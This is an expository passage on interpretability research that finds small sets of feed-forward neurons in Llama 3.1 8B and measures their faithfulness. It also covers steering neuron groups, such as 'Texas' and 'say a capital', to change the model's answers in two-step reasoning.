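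To test a set of neurons C, Arora and colleagues keep it active and fix all other neurons at their average activations. They measure faithfulness, the share of the model's normal behaviour that survives:

faithfulness = (m_C − m_0) / (m_full − m_0)

Here m_C is the outcome with only the selected neurons active, m_full is the outcome in the intact model, and m_0 is the outcome with every neuron fixed. If these are 3.6, 4 and 0, faithfulness is 0.9. They also fix only the selected neurons, which should destroy the behaviour.

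About 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly on 40 new pairs for each type of sentence. That is a tiny share of the roughly 459,000 feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, even with a neuron counted separately at each position in the text. Sparse autoencoder features gave similar results but required extra training.

When Arora and colleagues used the coordinates of the feed-forward block's output instead of its neurons, they needed about 100 times as many units. They attribute the difference to the neurons' privileged basis. This is some of the best evidence that the choice between the two meanings of "neuron" matters in practice, although it comes from a decoder and from a test of causal effects rather than prediction.

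Their second task requires two steps of reasoning. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The method selected 257 neurons for this question. Arora and colleagues picked 23 of them by hand and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a suitable factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states.

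By changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group, Arora and colleagues could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions. This effect is stronger than the one Niu and colleagues found in BERT, where zeroing the plural neuron rarely changed which word was more probable. The interventions differ, though, because Arora and colleagues tried several strengths and could amplify the neuron as well as suppress it.

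The grouping of the neurons is less certain than the effects of steering them. Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons partly because the neurons' automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful, and excluded 12 others from all circuits by hand. A fair check would be to form groups of the same size from the remaining selected neurons, steer them by the same factors and see how often the answer changes in an equally specific way.
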